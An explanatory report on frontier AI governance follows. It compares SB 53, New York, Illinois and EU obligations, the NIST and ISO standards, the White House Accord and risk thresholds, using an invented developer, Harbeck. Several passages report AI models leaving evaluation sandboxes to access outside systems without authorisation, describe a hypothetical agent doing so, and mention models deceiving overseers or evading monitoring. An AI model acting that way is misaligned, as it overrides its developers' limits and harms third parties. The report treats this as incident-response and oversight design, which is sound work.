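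Monday's theft was reportable only in Europe, but another kind of incident is reportable only in the United States. Suppose that during ordinary work, outside any test designed to provoke it, Harbeck's model deceives the company to get around its monitoring, and that this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody is hurt and no data leaves the company. All three states count this as a critical safety incident, but none of the four EU tiers in METR's summary covers it.

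A company that builds its incident process around one law's definition will miss events that another law covers. OpenAI uses an internal incident plan with a broader scope than any of the laws. Staff first decide whether something is a safety incident in the company's own terms, then work out which authorities they must notify. That order seems right, especially with a 24-hour deadline.

Developers may eventually have to file fewer reports. California and New York can each designate a federal reporting rule that would count as compliance with their own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois can do so too, but only if the federal regime also requires independent audits.

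### One document or two

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is the frontier AI framework that California law requires of the company. In the EU, it is the public summary of a separate safety and security framework, since the EU's code requires signatories to share the full version with the AI Office. OpenAI names only these two regimes in it, but New York and Illinois require frameworks to cover the same ten subjects as California, so most of the text should be reusable there.

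OpenAI has kept its older Preparedness Framework as well. OpenAI (2026) calls that policy the foundation of its approach and says the new document applies the policy's relevant parts to particular legal duties. Anthropic similarly has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Each company therefore has one document for regulators and another for its own policy. The alternative is for a company to publish its safety policy as its legal framework, so that a single document serves both purposes.

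Using a single document has several advantages. Staff follow the same rules that outsiders read. The company can't advertise a strict policy while being legally accountable only for a milder one, and different teams can't introduce inconsistencies by editing separate texts.

The case for two documents starts with California, where a framework legally binds the company that wrote it. Every ambitious promise adds to the company's legal exposure, so its lawyers have a reason to trim the promises. A separate voluntary policy can go further, change without the public justification that state laws require for material changes to a framework, and cover models that the laws miss. OpenAI gives this last reason itself, saying that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal computing thresholds. That would help with the small, specialised but dangerous model that Governor Newsom had in mind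 when he vetoed SB 1047.

The obvious drawback is that the strongest promises end up in the document that is hardest to enforce, while the legal one can be quite loose. For example, OpenAI commits in its compliance document only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", a promise that seems difficult to break.

SB 53 still partly covers OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework. The law forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about how they manage catastrophic risk, though it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. It also defines a frontier AI framework by its contents. The Preparedness Framework fits that definition rather well, so an attorney general could argue that the policy binds OpenAI too. OpenAI's compliance document makes that argument a little easier because it refers readers to an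 appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment.

Two documents are probably better for now, mainly because a single binding one would tend to shrink towards the legal minimum. But a company that uses two should publish a list of the differences between them, so that readers don't have to compare them line by line.

### Where the laws don't fit together

OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for both California's "catastrophic risk" and the EU's "systemic risk", which overlap but are not the same.

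California's law counts a disaster only if it happens in one of a few listed ways. One is a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack on a hospital network doesn't count if a criminal directs the model step by step, however many people die. The EU's category of cyber offence has no such condition. The EU also covers harmful manipulation, which California's definition leaves out.

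OpenAI uses the EU's four risk categories, a wider list than California's: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It puts California's separate item on crimes that a model commits by itself, such as theft or extortion, under loss of control. Each category except manipulation has a set of risk tiers. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release will help more than testing beforehand.

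Using the wider list is lawful, since California lets a framework cover more than the law requires. But it creates a new legal risk, because a promise about manipulation that OpenAI made to meet EU rules is now part of a document that California's attorney general can enforce. It is unclear whether a court would fine a company for breaking a promise about a risk outside SB 53's definition.

Merging definitions can also drop parts of them. SB 53 covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, but OpenAI's definition uses the phrase "greater than 50 fatalities" and leaves out injuries. The figure follows the word "including", so OpenAI can reply that injuries fall under the more general phrase "severe harm". The omission may only be loose drafting, but in a statutory document that can become a legal problem.

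The most serious mismatch concerns internal use. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI applies its processes to models it has deployed externally, but to internal ones only "in some cases" and only for the risk of circumventing oversight, which is just one example in the statute. OpenAI's stated scope doesn't obviously cover an employee who misuses an unreleased model to plan a biological attack, although California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "use" of a model.

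OpenAI may still comply with California law, because SB 53 requires only a description of the company's approach, even if that approach is narrow. A brief answer will be riskier once New York's requirement for detail takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU code is little help to the drafter here, because EU law mostly covers models on the market.

Separate companies can remain responsible for compliance even when one document covers several laws. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, and the Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

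The workable design for a company like Harbeck is a common core with short annexes. The core can cover thresholds, tests, safeguards, security and the names of the decision-makers, because every regime requires something on them. The annexes would hold what is specific to one law or jurisdiction: each law's definition of harm, the American rules on internal use, the EU's manipulation category, the responsible legal entity and the reporting deadlines. Harbeck will probably have to edit the annexes often. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", so even which companies need a framework could change within a year or two.

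## Running a company by a risk-management standard

Harbeck's lawyers now know what the company's framework has to cover. Someone still has to keep doing the promised work and keep records that an outsider can check. Many companies take their method for this from a risk-management standard. The two best known for AI are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Large developers also have a legal reason to look at them, because SB 53 requires each one to describe how it has used national and international standards.

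A standard of this type combines guidance, controls and evidence. Guidance is advice, which a company may ignore. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the text of standard 42001, defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". Examples include a filter on a model's answers and a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights. According to a note to the definition, controls may not always have the effect people assume. Evidence consists of records that show whether people operated a control and what happened when they did.

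### The NIST framework

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. It is still the current version and is free to download, according to the project's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework's practical part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists 72 outcomes in 19 categories under four functions.

- Govern covers the organisation itself, including its policies, roles and training. One outcome is that senior executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk.
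- Map covers what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt. The company estimates how likely and how large each impact is, and writes down its risk tolerance.
- Measure covers testing before release and monitoring afterwards. A company also records the risks that it can't measure.
- Manage covers what the company does about the results: whether to go ahead, which risks to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept, and how to switch off a system that misbehaves.

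NIST wrote these outcomes without prescribing how to reach them. A companion Playbook suggests actions for each outcome, but NIST describes it as neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full. A company can pick the outcomes that suit it and work through the functions in any order, although NIST expects most users to set up Govern first and then move to Map.

The Map function works better for a hospital's scheduling tool than for a frontier model because it starts from the system's intended use and setting. A general-purpose model may have millions of users with purposes its developer never considered. NIST acknowledges in the main document that developers often won't know how other people will use their systems.

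NIST adapts the framework to a technology or a sector through profiles. The generative AI profile, released in July 2024, is the closest to frontier work. NIST explains in the introduction that it concentrates on governance, tracing where content came from, testing before deployment and disclosing incidents. In April 2026, NIST published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

NIST is revising version 1.0. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). One category under Govern concerns workforce diversity, so NIST will probably change or remove it. None of these deletions affects testing or risk tolerance, but a company that files its records under NIST's outcome numbers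 may have to relabel some records.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to control its own work. The requirements are in seven clauses: context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Most use the word "shall". For example, top management shall establish an AI policy, and the company shall keep records of what it did about its risks. Davies points out in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* that an organisation seeking a certificate has to follow all of these clauses.

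Companies have more choice over the controls. One annex lists them in about four pages, and a second gives some 25 pages of guidance on carrying them out. A company can leave out a listed control or add its own. It records these choices in a "statement of applicability", which explains why it included or excluded each control and has to cover every risk the company has identified.

The clauses have the same structure and much the same wording as those in ISO's other management standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. A company certified to ISO/IEC 27001 can therefore reuse its document control, internal audits and management reviews.

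The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001 is current. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved it as a European standard in March 2026 without changing the text. The standard requires each company to decide whether climate change is a relevant issue, a small requirement that now contrasts with the White House's orders to NIST.

### One control, from guideline to evidence

Both standards call for a record of known risks, usually called a risk register. For example, an entry for Harbeck's biology filter would record that, before release, outside experts got past the filter in 14 of 2,000 attempts and the release committee accepted the remaining risk.

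Under the Measure function, NIST expects a company to have methods, staff and documents in place to track existing, unanticipated and emerging risks. The suggested actions in NIST's Playbook, which myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.1* reposts, include comparing users' feedback with the company's own measurements and timing how long staff take to respond to errors. The Playbook's *Manage* section advises companies to mark which residual risks they have accepted, transferred or only slightly reduced.

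Next, the entry needs an owner. NIST asks companies to document roles and make them clear to everyone, while ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign authority along with responsibility. Harbeck gives the entry to its head of biological safeguards, who can order changes to the filter, rather than to a compliance officer who could only send reminders.

| Field | Harbeck's entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A user gets weapons advice past the biology filter |
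| Likelihood | 14 of 2,000 expert attempts succeeded (0.7%) |
| Severity | Could contribute to a mass-casualty attack |
| Response | Reduce with the filter and account monitoring; accept the rest |
| Accepted by | Release committee, on the day of approval |
| Owner | Head of biological safeguards |
| Review | Monthly, and whenever someone finds a new method |
| Proof | Test logs, committee minutes, version number of the tested filter |

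The table alone proves little, because someone could have filled it in just before an audit. More useful evidence connects the entry to records of actual work, such as the dates on the test logs and the version number of the filter now running.

Suppose a user reports, five weeks after release, a method of disguising a weapons question as a chemistry exercise. The owner adds the method to the entry, engineers change the filter, and the experts repeat their 2,000 attempts using the new method as well. This time nine succeed. The entry now has two results, two dates and a reason for the change, and an auditor can trace each to a log or an email.

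ISO/IEC 42001 adds an internal audit and a review by top management. Harbeck's internal auditor might pick ten entries a year and trace each one to its source. An unapproved switch to a cheaper filter would be a nonconformity, ISO's term for a requirement that the company has not met. Harbeck would then have to deal with the cause as well as restore the old filter, perhaps by blocking any filter change that the owner hasn't approved.

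### Choosing between the two

| | NIST AI RMF 1.0 | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Free text, plus staff time | Paid text, staff time, internal audits and a certifier's fees |
| What a company commits to | As many of the 72 outcomes as it likes | Every clause, and a stated reason for each control left out |
| Certificate | None | Available from outside certifiers |
| Defence under state law | Texas names the generative AI profile | Probably counts in Texas as another recognised framework |
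| Standing in the EU | None | A European standard, but adoption alone gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act |

Most of the cost is staff time under either standard. A certificate is worth the extra cost mainly when customers ask for one, because it saves them from inspecting the company themselves. Marlow Labs, the smaller invented developer with $200 million in revenue, would do well to start with NIST's outcomes and put off certification until a large customer insists on it. Harbeck probably needs both, using the generative AI profile to help find risks and ISO/IEC 42001 to organize the resulting work.

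In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI lists ISO 27001 certification among its security checks, but it describes its approach to frontier risk only as "informed by" ISO 42001 and the NIST framework. Outsiders can check a certification much more easily than a claim that a standard informed the company's approach.

At least two US states have passed laws that offer companies a legal defence for following a recognised standard. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company that finds its own violation through internal review, provided it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 had a similar defence that named both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators postponed that act before it took effect, so a company would need to check the current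 text before relying on the defence.

Neither defence is much help to a frontier developer worried about catastrophic risk. The Texas act mostly prohibits intentional abuses, such as building AI to encourage self-harm, and Colorado's act covered decisions about things like jobs and housing. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois offer no such defence, so California can fine Harbeck for breaking its own published framework even if it meets every NIST outcome.

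A standard can matter in court even if no clause says so. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that regulators and plaintiffs may come to use NIST's draft on AI and cybersecurity as a benchmark for reasonable care. That would help companies that follow the guidance and hurt those that can't explain why they ignored it.

### Where the EU's harmonised standards stand

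In EU law, a harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July and described it as part of a broader suite of standards. According to Digital Policy Alert, EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision.

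The decision concerns high-risk AI systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for, such as sorting job applicants. Fine explains in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* that providers of these systems must follow detailed rules on risk management, training data and documentation, and pass a conformity assessment before selling them. If Harbeck sold a hiring tool in Europe, EN 18286 would help with that product but would not cover the systemic-risk duties on Harbeck's general-purpose model. The code of practice is still the main way to meet those duties.

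ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, although its European edition carries an EN number. CEN's approval obliges national standards bodies to adopt the text, but the legal presumption of conformity depends on the Commission listing the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 helps a company pursue its own objectives responsibly, whereas CEN-CENELEC wrote EN 18286 for "EU AI Act regulatory purposes", in the words of its title.

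### Who decides and who checks

The people who build a model know the most about it and have the most to gain from releasing it. NIST therefore recommends that the people who verify a model be separate from those who build and use it.

Six companies accepted a version of this principle on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of "controls and audits" at length. These layers overlap a good deal with the three lines of defence, an older scheme that many banks and other large companies already use and that the Institute of Internal Auditors now promotes as the Three Lines Model.

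| People | White House Accord | Three lines of defence |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that train and run the models | Monitor capabilities and alignment, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | First line: own the risks and the controls |
| Risk and compliance staff | Not mentioned separately | Second line: set rules, advise and challenge the operating teams |
| Internal auditors | An internal team makes sure that controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Third line: check everyone else in management's chain and report to the board |
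| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assesses independently whether the controls work | Outside the three lines |
| Board of directors | An independent committee oversees the system and receives reports from the teams and auditors | Above the three lines |

The accord improves on the older scheme by making an outside assessor part of the basic structure, but its checks inside the company are weaker. The three lines separate the staff who help managers control a risk from the auditors who later judge that help. Under the accord, one internal team could do both jobs. At Harbeck, for example, the people who designed the filter's monitoring might also certify that the monitoring works.

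The accord also leaves each company to decide who can stop a release, because its four layers cover only whether controls work as intended and whether someone fixes the faults. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that inform the written justification for accepting a model's risk. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework.

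Harbeck could sensibly have its safeguard teams run the tests, its release committee decide on releases, and an internal audit team, uninvolved in either, check the records. The board committee should hear from the auditors without the chief executive in the room, and should be told of any release that went ahead despite a written objection from the risk staff.

This last rule deals with a real problem. On the day the companies signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is right, the staff responsible for spotting the danger did spot it, so more checking at their level would have changed little. The accord's board committee might have helped, but only if someone had passed it the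 warnings.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Amodei's description seems more accurate, because the accord creates no new legal requirements and leaves the companies to work out standards and best practices at later meetings.

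### When a test goes wrong

The accord's wording about models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways follows several disclosures in 2026. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

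These incidents happened during pre-release safety testing, so a framework whose controls begin at the release decision would have missed them. Older computer security procedures don't quite fit either, because they mostly assume an outside intruder, whereas here the company itself was running the model.

In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. The practices cover incidents in which an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, acts without instruction in ways that undermine its operator's controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists the five phases of handling an incident as preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting.

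Suppose Harbeck is testing how well a new agent finds security flaws in a copy of a company network. The copy should have no connection to the internet, but an engineer has left one open for software updates. The agent finds the connection and uses it to log in to a real company's server.

If Harbeck has prepared well, the staff on duty already know who may stop a test, and the logs are stored where the agent can't alter them. An alarm on outgoing traffic detects the connection within minutes. The duty engineer stops the agent, cancels every password and key it could have used, and saves the logs. Before any agent resumes work, Harbeck confirms that it has contained this one, which means checking its other test environments for the same open connection. It also notifies the company whose server the agent entered, and its lawyers work out which authorities to notify and by when.

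The incident then goes into the risk record. ISO/IEC 42001 defines corrective action as action that removes the cause of a failure and prevents it from happening again, so closing one connection isn't enough. Harbeck might require someone outside the testing team to try to reach the internet from inside the environment before any test of hacking skills begins. OpenAI's incident plan has a similar step, in which staff look for the root cause, make longer-term fixes and may hold a retrospective.

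At a 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents, some of the more than 400 participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Harbeck's alarm should therefore cut the connection automatically, then call the engineer. NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunction, since a system can be technically secure and still do harm.

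### A well-run system around a dangerous model

ISO/IEC 42001 defines effectiveness as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". If its plan was too modest, a company can be fully effective by this definition and still release a dangerous model.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires each organisation to set its own criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but it doesn't specify which risks are acceptable. NIST likewise states that its framework does not prescribe risk tolerance. It does advise companies to stop development and deployment safely where catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks well enough. But each company judges for itself whether such risks are present and what counts as managing them well enough.

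Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company also sets the boundaries of its own management system, which may cover only part of the company. Harbeck could certify the division that runs its customer-service chatbot and leave out the laboratory that trains its frontier models. The certificate would be genuine, but a customer who didn't read the scope statement could easily assume it covered the laboratory too.

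Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and in 2026 it disclosed the four testing incidents. The certificate is about how the company manages AI, so the incidents don't show that the certifier made a mistake. A good management system may have helped Anthropic find and report them. But the certificate didn't cover whether the models would stay inside their test environments, and anyone who took it as a sign that they would was misreading it.

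The standards also apply to the model itself. One NIST outcome is that a company demonstrates that a system is safe before deploying it and that its residual risk stays within tolerance. This is a serious requirement for a system whose failures people can count, such as software that reads X-rays. It is much weaker for a frontier model, because NIST also reports that experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk and that people can game or oversimplify the existing measures. NIST also says that a risk-management framework may not yet be readily applicable where questions about tolerance remain unresolved.

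Management systems are still worth having. Without the record, Harbeck might never learn that someone had changed its filter, and people would have to rely on memory for the committee's approval. The record shows that the company accepted a 0.7% failure rate, who accepted it and on what day. Whether 0.7% is low enough depends on how many skilled people will try and how much harm one success could do, and neither standard provides those figures.

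## Choosing the risks and setting thresholds

Harbeck's committee accepted a filter that 0.7% of expert attempts got past, but nobody in the room could say how many disasters that might allow. To find out, the company has to estimate how its model could lead to a disaster. It also has to decide how much extra danger it will accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains how to get from a list of dangers to a threshold with a required safeguard.

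### From a list of dangers to a paired threshold

A company's list of risks starts with published catalogues. Campos and colleagues would let the company drop a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and the company writes down why. Catalogues miss some risks, so testers should also explore the model without a fixed list of topics, which is called open-ended red-teaming. They might find, for example, that a model trained on little dangerous biology can help with it once a user pastes in the right papers.

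The next step is risk modelling, which means working out stage by stage how a model's ability could lead to harm and estimating the chance of each stage. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have done this for decades, using event trees, which run forward from a first fault to its consequences, and fault trees, which run backward from a failure to its causes. A score on a standard test can't replace this work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) points out that such a score leaves out how a model's abilities interact and the exact path to harm.

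The company then states its risk tolerance as a yearly probability and severity. Where severity is hard to measure, Campos and colleagues would accept a description of a scenario and its probability, such as a 10% yearly limit on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the tolerance at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years for a single aircraft in constant flight. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI too, but since none has, they ask companies to write down their own.

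Finally, the company turns the tolerance into pairs of measures. Each pair has a key risk indicator, which measures danger (a test score, for example), and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, requires "security level 3" protection for its weights. This pairing is meant to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

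Once a company has set any two of its risk tolerance, danger threshold and required safeguard, the third follows. Few strong safeguards exist against the worst dangers, so often a company can adjust only how capable a model it builds. If it can't reach the required level of control, Campos and colleagues want it to stop development until it can.

### Harbeck's biology threshold in numbers

Suppose Harbeck's staff model one route to disaster, in which a small group without expert training tries to make and release a known biological agent. They guess that 20 such groups make a serious attempt each year. They put a group's chance of success at 20% for planning the attack, 10% for getting the materials, 10% for making the agent and 50% for releasing it. Multiplying these gives each group a 0.1% chance of completing all four steps, so the expected rate is 0.02 disasters a year, or one every 50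 years on average.

An unprotected model that just reaches Harbeck's threshold would double the planning figure to 40%. The staff also guess that its advice on failed experiments would raise the chance of making the agent from 10% to 25%. Together, these changes would raise each group's chance of success to 0.5% and the expected number of disasters to 0.10 a year, which is 0.08 more than without the model.

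If Harbeck tolerates an addition of 0.01, its safeguards must stop at least 87.5% of the added danger (1 − 0.01 ÷ 0.08).

A filter that blocks 99.3% of attempts seems to meet that target easily, but the two percentages measure different things. Attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of success, someone who tried 19 times would have a 12.5% chance of getting through, and someone who tried 100 times would have about a 50% chance. The filter is therefore good enough only if Harbeck's account monitoring cuts off most attackers before about their twentieth try. (Real attempts aren't independent, since a method that works once will often work again, and people share methods.)

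Harbeck has test data for only one of these numbers, the planning figure. The others are specialists' guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| What changes | Disasters a year without the model | With the model | Added | Share that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original guesses) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 87.5% |
| The model helps only with planning | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 50% |
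| The model also doubles the chance of getting materials | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 94.4% |
| 40 groups try each year | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 93.8% |
| 5 groups try, and the model helps only with planning | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 | None |
| Harbeck tolerates only 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 99.9% |

Harbeck's planning test would give the same result in every row, yet the required safeguard ranges from nothing to almost total protection. Harbeck should probably pay for a laboratory study of whether the model helps people make the agent before it refines any other guess, because this one moves the required protection from 50% to 87.5%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) lists finding such bottlenecks among the uses of a risk model.

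Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, did the same kind of calculation with real data on cybercrime. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, then added their own guesses about how much AI would increase the number and success of attacks. On those figures, a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to that cost if anyone could use it. To keep the increase below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what open access would allow.

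The $500 billion estimate could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion, and the results scale with it, so the 1.5% could range from about 0.7% to 7%. Almost three-quarters of the added harm comes from many small losses to phishing and other mass-market crime, whereas SB 53 is about single disasters. Anterola and colleagues strongly claim only that harm from open access to such a model exceeds the $1 billion line across the whole range. They found the evidence on biological weapons too weak to support any number.

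### Thresholds at three companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind state their thresholds almost entirely in words. The table below compares OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. It leaves out Tier 1, OpenAI's mildest tier.

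| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tier 2: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Tier 3: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and runs new kinds of attack from a general goal | No threshold | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
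| Biological and chemical weapons | Tier 2: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Tier 3: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat by itself | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training. New weapons: replaces scarce, world-leading specialists | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale"; an earlier level covers "significant" harm |
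| Loss of control, including sabotage | Tier 2: matches an expert on long tasks and reliably evades monitoring. Tier 3: outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control | Staff rely heavily on the system, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | An earlier level only: the company can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control |
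| Automated AI research | Part of the loss-of-control tiers | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | AI use makes progress "substantially" faster than historical rates, or a model can do the work of any Google team improving AI at similar cost |

The three companies come closest to agreeing on known biological weapons, where all of them worry about people with little expertise or money. They differ most on hacking. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy said that cyberattacks could pose serious risks but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

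In April 2026, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in the "High" cyber category of its Preparedness Framework and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, but Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Anthropic restricted Mythos anyway, though its written policy would have allowed a wider release.

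The companies also attach different responses to their thresholds. Google DeepMind comes nearest to the paired indicators that Campos and colleagues want. It recommends a level of protection for the model weights at each critical capability level, on a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends level 2, plus extra defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, for weapons and hacking, and level 4 for full automation of AI research. DeepMind says that defenders could use automation against hackers too, so the benefit of higher security for hacking would probably not justify the harm to innovation. It also says that the whole field would have to adopt level 4 together.

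For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry list unilaterally. OpenAI says it tailors safeguards to a model's capability and how it releases the model, but it does not assign a strength of safeguard to each tier.

DeepMind added "tracked" levels in April so that it would start managing a danger before it became severe. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomed this but noted that the framework never explains how "significant" harm from weapons differs from "severe" harm. The researcher also called the definition of the level for stealthy models notably vague, and said that level was arguably the most important of the new ones to get right.

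### Ability or risk

Harbeck's limit of 0.01 disasters a year is a risk threshold, because it sets how much danger is too much. Its rule about doubling people's scores is a capability threshold, because it concerns what the model can do. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

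That seems right for Harbeck, because it can measure the planning score in a few weeks, while nobody can count the groups trying to build a weapon. The drawback is that a capability threshold doesn't respond to changes in the world. If the number of groups doubled, a model with the same score would add twice the danger, and the company would notice only if it kept its risk model up to date.

OpenAI defines its cyber tiers by what a model can do, while DeepMind defines its cyber level by the added harm that results. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" category without reaching DeepMind's level. DeepMind's wording has the form of a risk threshold but doesn't put a figure on "severe" harm, so an outsider can't do the division that gave Harbeck its 87.5%.

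### Risk compared with what

The companies judge how much help a model gives by comparing it with a world that has weaker AI or none. OpenAI's Tier 2 for weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. These fixed baselines stop a threshold from shifting as powerful AI becomes normal.

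However, the companies may also consider their competitors when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind says that if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces that provision to version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework and reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar one, which lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection.

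Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could collectively weaken standards. Suppose a rival already sells a model as capable as Harbeck's with no filter. The world can then expect 0.10 disasters a year whatever Harbeck does, so Harbeck's release adds almost no risk and, by this measure, needs no filter. If the rival later considers installing a filter, it can point to Harbeck's unfiltered model and decide not to. Both companies have followed their rules, and the expected number of disasters is still 0.10 a year.

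Anthropic argues for taking competitors into account because the total risk depends on every developer. In its view, a careful company that stops alone may let the least careful ones set the pace and lose its own ability to do safety research. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to bring the risk of its own models down to an acceptable level whatever others did. Since February 2026 it has made that kind of promise only for certain situations, such as when it is clearly in the lead.

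Anthropic has kept some checks on this reasoning. It commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the added risk is small. If the comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. Other companies could easily adopt these checks, and readers would then see the 0.10 as well as the "almost nothing". But disclosure doesn't give Harbeck or its rival a reason to install the first filter. Only a rule that binds both would do that, and Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge every developer's safety case.

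A shared limit would also address a simpler problem, which is that the risks from different developers add up. Campos and colleagues define tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI. If eight developers each allow themselves 0.01 disasters a year, together they could add 0.08, as much as Harbeck's model would add without safeguards.

### Flexible words and fixed numbers

Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance because they could miss new dangers or trigger too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

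Events have supported this argument. Campos and colleagues used a score of 60% on Cybench in their example. By mid-2026 the best models scored about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the test for their own proposal because it could no longer measure progress. A company that had written the 60% threshold into its framework in early 2025 would have needed a new threshold within about a year.

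Vague wording can also make a company more careful. The developers that strengthened their safeguards in 2025 without proof of danger treated the uncertainty in their own thresholds as a reason to act.

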